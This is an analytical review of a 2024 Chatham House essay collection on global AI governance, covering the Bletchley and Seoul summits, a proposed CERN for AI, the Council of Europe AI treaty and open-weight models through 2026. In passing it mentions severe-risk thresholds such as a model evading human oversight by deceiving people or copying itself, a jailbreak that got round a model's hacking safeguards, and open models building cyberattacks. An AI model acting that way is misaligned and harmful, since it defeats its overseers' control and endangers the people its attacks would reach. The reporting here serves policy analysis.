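# Chatham House's 2024 essays on global AI governance

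## What is the collection, and what does it say about the Bletchley and Seoul summits?

*Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, is a collection of nine essays on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Chatham House (formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a London policy institute, published it on 7 June 2024, sixteen days after an international AI summit closed in Seoul and seven months after the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England. Most of the essays propose or examine ideas for filling gaps in governance, such as an international laboratory, a treaty or a public AI company, rather than taking stock of the two summits.

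The project began in 2023, when Chatham House asked the technology and policy experts in its network for their big questions about AI. Ten people wrote the nine essays, which include an introduction by the editor, Alex Krasodomski, and a final chapter with two authors. The nine do not include the foreword by Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director.

| Chapter | Author | Post in June 2024 | Subject |
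|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Krasodomski | Research lead on public AI and digital infrastructure, Chatham House | Introduction: why AI governance falls short |
| 2 | Elliot Jones | Senior researcher, Ada Lovelace Institute | An international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre |
| 3 | Thomas Schneider | Ambassador and director of international affairs, Swiss Federal Office of Communications | The Council of Europe's AI treaty |
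| 4 | Kathleen Siminyu | Machine learning fellow, Mozilla Foundation | AI built by local communities, mainly in Africa |
| 5 | Alek Tarkowski | Director of strategy, Open Future, a European non-profit | Open-source AI |
| 6 | Arthur Gwagwa | Research fellow, Utrecht University | AI as a new form of colonialism |
| 7 | Brandon Jackson | Product innovation expert, Public AI Network | A public "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC |
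| 8 | Micaela Mantegna | Affiliate, Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University | An ethics test for automated decisions |
| 9 | Mira Lane and Stacey King | Senior director of the Envisioning Studio and director of trust strategy, both at Google | Cooperation between companies, governments and others |

Krasodomski describes the contributors as bringing perspectives from Africa, Europe, Latin America, the UK and the US. Asia's absence from that list is a real gap in a work on global governance, since China is one of the two leading AI powers and South Korea had just hosted the second summit.

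The paper discloses two connections with Google. Krasodomski thanks Google Search, whose support for Chatham House's technology work made the publication possible, and the biographies show that Lane and King were Google employees. According to an editor's note beside the treaty essay, Schneider chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty, so his chapter is an account of his own work. Only the biographies show that Jackson, who proposes the public AI company, worked with a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, and that Krasodomski was a fellow of the same coalition. None of this shows that anyone slanted the content, and Tarkowski's chapter criticizes Google for no longer sharing its innovations. But these ties still matter when reading Schneider's praise for the treaty or the Google employees' explanation of why industry needs to be involved.

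Chatham House "does not express opinions of its own", according to a notice at the end of the paper, and each author is responsible for his or her own text. Krasodomski's introduction connects the essays, but the authors do not all agree. For instance, Schneider presents a European treaty as a model for the world, while Gwagwa sees European regulation as one more foreign imposition on Africa.

### What the summits produced

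The British government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They mainly discussed "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the first day, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union agreed to the text in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies that could differ from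 country to country, and meet again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the leading AI companies and agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). To do its share of the testing, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a government body that examines advanced models and researches their risks. The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They left harder ideas for later summits, such as turning voluntary commitments into law and presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. In *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, a report for TIME, Perrigo (2023) described the details of the testing agreement as "light", and the headline called the summit's progress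 "limited, but meaningful".

The Seoul summit, on 21–22 May 2024, produced more documents than Bletchley, though fewer people attended in person. The leaders met online and the ministers in person. Ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and in an annex they stated a "shared ambition" to link their safety institutes in an international network (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). By then the US, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, which put the British institute's initial funding at £100 million. The network launched in San Francisco that November (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

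Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, state the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and set out how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise is strong on paper, but the companies would set these levels themselves, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and no law required them to keep the promise. Bengio welcomed it and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. More organisations had joined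 by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, and to aim for proposals before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a model might cross such a threshold if, for example, it helped someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

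Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, assessed the summit fairly favourably in *The AI Seoul Summit*. They conceded that attendance had fallen and saw some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda had diluted the focus on safety, but they thought the growth of the safety institutes and the agreement to connect them made the meeting worthwhile. A later review of the series, IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, lists three early achievements: the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments and the scientific report.

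### What the collection reports of them

None of those three achievements appears in the collection, and neither does the word "Bletchley". Only Maddox and Jones refer to the summits by name, and Maddox has little interest in what the governments agreed. She opens her foreword with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, using the Bletchley summit as an occasion to interview the entrepreneur Elon Musk. For Maddox, the elected leader of a G7 country putting questions to a businessman captured a shift of power from states towards technology companies.

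Jones briefly discusses the summits as policy. He writes that they "aimed to start an international discussion around AI safety" and led to national safety institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Canada. He notes that the institutes had begun to sign agreements with one another and that there was a "shared ambition" to form a network, a phrase that comes from the Seoul statement, though he does not cite it. But there was still no "single, coordinated global institution" to promote or research safer AI, he writes, which leads him to discuss a CERN for AI. He ends by advising policymakers to weigh such proposals as further summits approach, and to build on the existing institutes.

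Jones gives the summits slightly too much credit for the British institute. Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023, six days before Bletchley opened, so the summit was at most a reason to found it and an occasion to launch it. The claim fits Japan and Canada better, since their institutes came later. Jones was right that a global institution was missing. The leaders in Seoul agreed to connect national bodies. Ideas for a single international body already existed, and Jones himself mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model, but the Seoul agreements contain no plan for one.

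The essays leave out more about the summits than they cover. None of them describes the content of either declaration, China's signature at Bletchley, the agreement on government testing, Bengio's report, the work on risk thresholds or the commitments companies made in Seoul. Jones does discuss earlier pledges from the summer of 2023, when leading AI companies promised to open their models to selected outside researchers. He doubts that these will mean much without "hard regulatory requirements", and the same doubt applies to the Seoul commitments.

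The collection says little about the summits, more likely because Chatham House wanted ideas for new mechanisms than because of a printing deadline. A deadline can't explain the treatment of Bletchley, which took place seven months before publication, and it only partly explains the treatment of Seoul. Four of the chapters cite the EU's final approval of its AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the sixteen companies signed their Seoul commitments, so somebody was still updating the text then. Chatham House's web page for the collection mentions regulations, open-source governance, treaties, research facilities and publicly owned corporations, but no summits. techUK's *Chatham House releases Nine Essays on Achieving Responsible AI* (2024), a summary by the British technology trade association, also passes over the summits.

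Jackson comes close to criticising Bletchley, though he doesn't name it. He argues that the British government had concentrated on making frontier systems safer and had "not engaged at all" with the public's worries about the effects of AI on jobs and society. He cites a YouGov poll from 1 November 2023, the day the summit opened, in which only 18 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly and 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. "Not at all" is too strong, because the UK government's own summary records discussion of bias, inequality and skills. Still, the concrete agreements at Bletchley concerned frontier models and offered little to voters worried about losing their jobs.

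### Krasodomski's diagnosis, and an earlier yardstick

Krasodomski doesn't assess the summits either, but he does judge the state of AI governance they left behind. He writes that it is insufficiently "incentivized", "resourced", "coordinated" and "representative". His reasons are scattered over three pages, and matching them to the four complaints takes some interpretation.

Incentives favour competition over restraint. Whoever leads in AI can expect economic advantage, military strength and a chance to spread their own values, so states compete for the lead while American and Chinese firms race for market share. On resources, Krasodomski points to a lack of public capacity. Governments have been slow to respond to digital technology and multilateral institutions slower, so rules usually arrive after company boardrooms have already set the standards in practice. He adds that democracies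 have mostly returned to the "comfortable" role of rule-maker and may leave authoritarian governments to build state-backed AI.

He argues that coordination is hard because technological power doesn't follow national borders or any existing set of international rules. The paper's unsigned summary gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which has no legal force outside the EU and clashes with the regulatory habits of the US and China. As for representation, access to connectivity, affordable mobile internet and digital investment remains very uneven, and the countries where most of the world's people live have too little influence over the technology their citizens use.

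This list of problems is persuasive, but Krasodomski asserts most of it without evidence. The introduction has two footnotes, and only the one on uneven access leads to data. His remedies fit some of the problems better than others. He calls for new treaties and institutions, investment, and above all clarity from everyone involved about their aims. A new institution could add expertise and give more countries a vote. It is harder to see why a government that expects to gain from the race would join an institution that slowed it down, and stating its aims clearly would not change them.

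A week before Bletchley, Chatham House had published more practical criteria for judging the summit. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) assumed that the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework, but held that it could still succeed if it established a shared understanding of the major risks, offered models for helping governments that lacked knowledge of AI, and started a process that gave due prominence to the Global South and other states without much AI capacity. Another test was momentum, including who would host the next meeting.

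No essay in the collection applies these tests, but the summit documents can be roughly judged against them. The summits made a real start on shared understanding, with a common text and a scientific report on the way, though participants at Bletchley disagreed about which risks should come first. Help for governments without expertise came through the safety institutes, but all ten countries behind the planned network were wealthy. The Bletchley testing group said only that it would "look to support" developing countries' capabilities "as appropriate".

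The record on the Global South is mixed. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration, and all but Brazil signed the ministerial statement in Seoul. But the Seoul leaders' declaration, like the earlier testing agreement, came from the same ten rich countries and the EU. Momentum was the easiest test to pass, since South Korea and France had already agreed to host summits. Chatham House had also suggested a hosting partnership with a country that lacked its own AI capacity, but neither the South Korean nor the French summit was hosted that way.

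The two lists overlap a good deal. Knowledge gaps are a matter of resources, the Global South's voice is a matter of representation, and coordination requires a shared view of the risks. None of the October 2023 tests concerns incentives, although the comment does describe the rivalry between the US and China. A summit could therefore have met every test without changing the motives for racing. Krasodomski later gave this problem much more weight. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the misalignment among the main players "cannot be resolved with better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles".

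## Could an international laboratory or a treaty fill the gap?

The second and third essays in the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues discuss arrangements more permanent than summits. Elliot Jones considers other people's proposal for a shared research laboratory modelled on CERN, but never quite endorses it. Thomas Schneider defends a treaty he helped to negotiate, which the Council of Europe had adopted three weeks before the collection appeared. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

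### Jones on a CERN for AI

Physicists such as Niels Bohr lobbied for a way to rebuild science after the war, and European governments founded CERN in 1954. By Jones's count it has 23 member states, 22 in Europe plus Israel. They fund it directly and share equipment that none could have afforded alone, above all the Large Hadron Collider. Each state sends two delegates to the governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists, but has only one vote. The council decides by simple majority. Jones thinks this structure, together with CERN's legal status as an intergovernmental organisation, shields it from companies and political pressure. He cites the council's suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022 as a sign that CERN can protect itself from the actions of one state, though it is equally a sign that politics affects CERN.

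An AI laboratory devoted to safety would need data centres, high-performance computers, and staff to deal with companies and governments and secure long-term funding. The hardest requirement is "structured access" to the newest commercial models, which lets outsiders test a model under controlled conditions without the company releasing it to everyone. Researchers would also want the training data and design documents. CERN's physicists run their own collider, but companies own the most powerful AI systems, so the laboratory would have to ask them for access.

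Jones mostly reports other people's claims about the benefits of an international laboratory. The computer scientist Gary Marcus argued that it could take safety research further than any one firm or country. Ian Hogarth, chair of the British safety institute, liked the idea of research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. The most concrete benefit is that the laboratory could produce things everyone can use but no company has much reason to pay for, such as tests of a model's robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias. Researchers from countries without much computing power could take part, and academics would have an alternative to joining a big technology company.

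But Jones lists many obstacles, beginning with cost and delay. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to the Large Hadron Collider over a decade. An AI laboratory could grow faster, since its operators could add processors and servers gradually, but it would still need chips that were in short supply in 2024.

Several of the other obstacles arise because companies are ahead in developing AI. A safety laboratory would probably not own the most capable systems, so it would know only what companies chose to share, unless the law required them to share more, as it does in aerospace. Even openly published findings would reach it late, and good researchers might not want to work behind the frontier. Moving them to an international institute could also take them away from the company laboratories where they can watch risks develop.

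Closer ties with the companies would keep the laboratory well informed, but could also let the companies dominate it. Thorough testing might require a copy of the model, which would make the laboratory a more attractive target for theft, and the model could then spread before anyone had tested it properly. Jones adds that research into a model's internal workings may not need the latest systems, which would reduce this risk for some of the work.

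Jones suggests CERN's voting rules as a template for preventing capture. Those rules would do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based. They might also make it harder to persuade either country to join, because each would contribute far more advanced AI than the other members but could be outvoted by countries that had none.

He also doubts that the CERN model suits AI safety. CERN does pure science, while the safety of an AI system depends partly on values and on how people use it, and some harms appear only after deployment. At best, a laboratory could address some of the risks, and it might distract governments from regulating the rest.

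Jones ends undecided. He calls a CERN for AI a credible model for some safety research but concedes that it may prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". The bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, or the UN's climate science panel, might offer better models. That was a reasonable position in 2024, though it gave policymakers little to act on.

The collection's unsigned summary makes a stronger claim for the laboratory than Jones does, calling it "an alternative way to coordinate global regulation" and listing its benefits but not the hurdles. Someone who read only the summary could mistake the laboratory for a regulator, but Jones proposes a research centre that he says would not replace national and local regulation. He treats it as a possible complement to treaties and standards bodies.

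### What governments have built since

The phrase "CERN for AI" has since caught on in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called for such an institution, and *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed one that would give leading researchers the resources and freedom to build AI that people can trust.

The European Commission's own, more modest project is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on EURAXESS, an EU portal for researchers, describes it as a "virtual institute envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". The pilot began on 3 November 2025, and the Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) gives better cancer treatments as an example of what it should achieve. According to CEPIS's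 *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, the pilot receives €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and another €600 million is to support access to "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres.

Researchers at the launch complained about RAISE's scale and pace. In Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, Jan Palmowski, who heads an association of research universities, supported the plan but wanted "much more ambitious funding" for the full version. According to the same article, projects might not start until 2028 or 2029 because most calls for proposals were in the 2026–27 programme. In June 2026 RAISE was still a pilot, and the Commission was looking for members of an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).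 The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that had drawn up the blueprint, feared in a press release on *the RAISE trilemma* that RAISE would lack focus and end up as "everything and nothing at once".

RAISE pools resources across borders, as CERN does, but it is a European network rather than a global laboratory, and safety is not its main purpose. The call for its basic research programme, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, starts from Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced funding, through a separate competition, for one project to train a frontier model and close Europe's gap in advanced AI. Krasodomski had complained that states were racing for advantage, and these plans would help Europe compete in that race.

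The national safety institutes, which Jones wanted policymakers to build on, have come closer to the work he had in mind. The British one alone started with roughly as much money as the RAISE pilot. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so Jones's doubt about promises of access without legal force applies to them too.

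Governments have also dropped the word "safety" from the names of three AI bodies. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's founders gave it neither a common laboratory nor a council like CERN's.

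### Schneider's case for a treaty

Schneider starts from the lack of common legal rules and compares AI with engines to explain what sort of rules he wants. Governments mostly regulate the machines that engines drive, the people who operate them, and the fuel and infrastructure, rather than covering everything engines do with a single "engine law". Air traffic rules are nearly uniform across the world, while road rules vary from place to place. He argues that AI rules should likewise depend on the risk of each use. A language model that suggests recipes would need little oversight, but the same model would need a lot if an official used it to decide asylum claims.

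Schneider admits that the comparison is imperfect. People can copy AI systems freely and send them across borders instantly, the systems can learn, and sometimes even their makers don't understand them. These differences weaken the case for regulating by use more than he allows. The severe risks that ministers discussed in Seoul come from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use, so something like an engine law makes sense for the most capable models. The EU's AI Act, which Schneider calls a milestone, already has special safeguards for some general-purpose systems.

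The treaty is a framework convention, which binds its parties to general principles and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. Schneider expects it to spread beyond Europe, as the Council of Europe's treaties on cybercrime and data protection did. Ten non-European states took part in the negotiations: the United States and Canada, five Latin American countries (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and Japan, Australia and Israel. The treaty had to be flexible to get them to join. Schneider writes that European governments and campaigners had to accept that they could not simply export a system built around the European Court of Human Rights.

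An interview-based study by Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains why Europe accepted a loose treaty. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The EU could accept loose terms because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway, and members such as Germany and France preferred wide membership to an ambitious text. The American negotiators refused binding rules for private companies, except those working for public bodies, because Congress had passed no law to base them on. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the Americans.

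### How far the treaty binds

The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) is legally binding on the states that ratify it. They must adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights, democratic processes and privacy, and to assess the risks of AI systems throughout the systems' life cycle. People whose rights an AI system violates must have an effective way to complain. The only reservation a state may make concerns the division of powers in federal states.

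Many of the duties are loose, however. States must promote reliability "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The treaty lists no banned uses, and each state need only assess whether to ban those it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because states may "maintain" existing measures, a government that thinks its laws are adequate could ratify without changing any of them.

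The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles or by "taking other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The European Commission (2025) described this as a choice when it proposed that the EU ratify.

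The convention obliges states to address risks from both public and private actors, as Schneider says, but he doesn't mention how different the two obligations are. Hoxtell goes too far the other way by describing most private activity as exempt. States have a duty concerning private companies, but they largely decide for themselves what it requires. The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how states' choices vary. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" without naming any.

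Schneider also omits three exclusions in the treaty. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion matters for frontier AI because the governments at Bletchley particularly wanted to examine models before release.

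According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits in that area. The European Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to negotiate on the subject, and the Americans accepted an exemption. The usual account that Washington weakened a European text therefore fits the clause on companies but not the national security exemption.

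Enforcement is weak. Each state must report on its measures to a conference of the member states within two years of joining, and periodically after that. It must also appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. States that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court, inspections or fines, and a state can leave with about three months' notice. Schneider expects the reports to make governments more accountable, and they may embarrass a government that does little, but they can't force it to do more.

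He also hopes that regulators will learn to work like software developers, issuing "updates" or "releases" in small, quick steps, perhaps with the help of AI. The treaty itself can't be updated that way, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so the quick steps would have to come from national law or supplementary agreements. National governments could move faster on their own, but their rules might then diverge, which is the problem the treaty was supposed to solve.

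### The critics and the negotiators' reply

Campaigners made their main objections before the text was final. In March 2024, the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) from ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil society law, warned that the treaty "risks giving companies a free pass". It called for equal treatment of the public and private sectors, with no blanket exemptions for security and defence. SecurityWeek quotes ECNL's legal expert, Francesca Fanucci, who doubted that anyone could enforce the principles because they were so "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

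Some of the criticism came from inside the Council of Europe. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of its Parliamentary Assembly, reported on the draft for the legal affairs committee. Her report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". The committee proposed to allow security exceptions only where necessary, remove the exclusion for defence and protect whistleblowers. None of these changes appears in the final treaty.

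Schneider had answered the main complaint before the last round of talks. In Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, he argued that other countries would not sign a treaty designed only for Europe, and that Europe would remain a "closed club" without the countries that have the largest AI industries. The American, Canadian, Japanese and British side also had a legal argument that human rights treaties traditionally protect people from the state, not from private parties. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank, replied that with AI the greatest threat comes from companies.

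The legal argument is the weaker of the two, at least in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights already expects states to protect people from abuses by private actors, as Ævarsdóttir points out. Schneider's practical argument is stronger, since the Americans had said they would not sign otherwise. But in a letter to the US secretary of state that Ævarsdóttir quotes, campaigners had suggested that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could take an exception for itself and leave the safeguards in place for everyone else. This did not appeal to Washington, Hoxtell suggests, because the flexible clause let the Americans sign without openly exempting their companies from a human rights treaty.

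The critics also have a good case about the procedure. Schneider writes in his essay that everyone involved could comment on the text until the end. Campaigners could submit comments and speak at plenary meetings, but only governments sat in the group that drafted the text. Schneider defended this to Swissinfo, saying delegates needed a setting in which they felt able to compromise. Campaigners cared most about the treaty's scope, but Ævarsdóttir, who attended several of the plenaries, writes that the drafting group settled it so late that there was "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

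### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the UK and the EU signed that day. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only the EU had ratified it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The Council of Europe (2026) gives the date of that ratification as 15 May in a separate notice.

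The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. The treaty then takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the last days of October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

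The treaty's reach is also narrower than Schneider hoped. Five of the ten non-European negotiating states have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Countries that took no part in the talks, such as China and India, can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the consent of every party. US ratification would require a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which Swissinfo considered almost unattainable even before the text was final. The concessions on private companies secured the US signature, but by late October 2026 no state outside Europe had ratified the treaty.

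## Who should build AI besides a few large companies?

In the foreword to the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues, Bronwen Maddox borrows the idea of a "technopolar" world from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They argued in 2023 that control of computing capacity, algorithms and data now brings power, as control of capital and territory always has. Besides Sunak's interview with Musk, Maddox cites the war in Ukraine, where the resistance relied on Musk's Starlink satellites and it was unclear who had the final say over their use.

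But Maddox points out that states still constrain technology companies. Indian authorities often shut down the internet, and American export controls on advanced chips affect where companies build factories. She thinks governments are weakest in the newest areas of technology, including AI, where they mostly arrive "too late or too poorly staffed to be seen as equals".

### The export order of June 2026

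Two years later, on 12 June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest and best models from Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government gave the order by letter. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

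Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5's users from using the hacking abilities of the underlying model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that rival models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop new releases across the industry, but it complied with the ban. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes similar pressure on OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the federal government had vetted.

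So Maddox's qualification holds up better than the "technopolar" claim, at least for the United States. Other governments have much less power over American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Countries that rely on American models now have to worry about decisions by the US government as well as by the companies.

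The episode also supports Maddox's complaint that governments lack expertise. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, and the government made its decision without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. The administration later drew up a framework for frontier models, which it calls voluntary and has not published. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) both describe the framework as licensing in practice.

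Maddox cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's advice that governments must learn to row the boat if they want to steer it. In AI, rowing means building models, and stopping a model is only steering. Three of the essays discuss who could build AI besides a few large companies.

### Tarkowski's case for open models

Alek Tarkowski argues that AI was developed openly and that companies are now closing it. Google and Facebook published the software frameworks that developers still use to build models, and Google's engineers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. But OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 in 2019, and by GPT-4 it no longer provided even basic documentation. The French company Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in mid-2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed less than a year later.

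Tarkowski writes that OpenAI launched in 2017, but its founders announced it in December 2015. OpenAI's retreat from openness was therefore slower than he implies, though this doesn't affect his argument. More seriously, he cites a 2017 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the view that openness would probably do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He leaves out Bostrom's warning that sharing source code and capabilities could make the race to build advanced AI closer, leaving developers less room for safety precautions.

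Tarkowski mainly argues that concentrated power is itself a basic risk of AI, and that only spreading access and control can reduce it. Otherwise schools, charities and small businesses may one day have to accept whatever a single company offers. He concedes that creating a new model is "prohibitively expensive", but adapting an existing one costs much less, so open models would let smaller organisations compete.

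Tarkowski's best example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together and released in July 2022. They published the code and documented the training data, and the model works in 46 languages. Tarkowski calls it fully open and comparable to GPT-3. But BLOOM's licence forbids some uses, which is similar to the legal limits he criticises in Meta's Llama models. GPT-3 was also already two years old when BLOOM was released. BLOOM showed that a public-interest project could build a large model, but not that it could keep up with the large companies.

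He asks governments for three things:

- **Proportionate rules.** Regulators should not burden open-source developers unduly, and should avoid licensing schemes that only large companies can afford to satisfy.
- **Governance of training data.** Creators should be able to opt out, and AI companies' profits should help to pay for the culture and knowledge their models use, perhaps through a levy.
- **Public investment.** Public research institutions and supercomputing centres are among the few bodies that could compete with the companies on research funding and computing.

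The obvious objection to open models is safety. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block requests or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once others have downloaded them. Tarkowski replies that openness lets more people look for bias and security flaws, and that most fears about AI are "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated" and help large companies entrench themselves. Companies may exaggerate risks for profit, but a warning that benefits them can still be true.

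By late 2026 the objection carried more weight, because open-weight models had come close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

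The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed steadily, either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, by Raschka's measure. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

Still, Tarkowski was right that the move towards closed models was not final. He did not foresee that the strongest open models would come from companies rather than from collaborations like BLOOM. The leading American open-weight model, according to Raschka, is Amazon's. Moonshot has commercial reasons for openness. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines.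 This spreads control over how people use AI much more than control over who builds it. Kimi is also far too large, at nearly three trillion parameters, for a school or library to run itself.

Some of the fears have also become more concrete. According to NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another open-weight model had used published security fixes to create working attacks before users received the updates.

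Moonshot took the risk seriously enough to weaken its next model. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws:

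| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the rest probably remained because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot also supports Tarkowski's case by arguing that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems.

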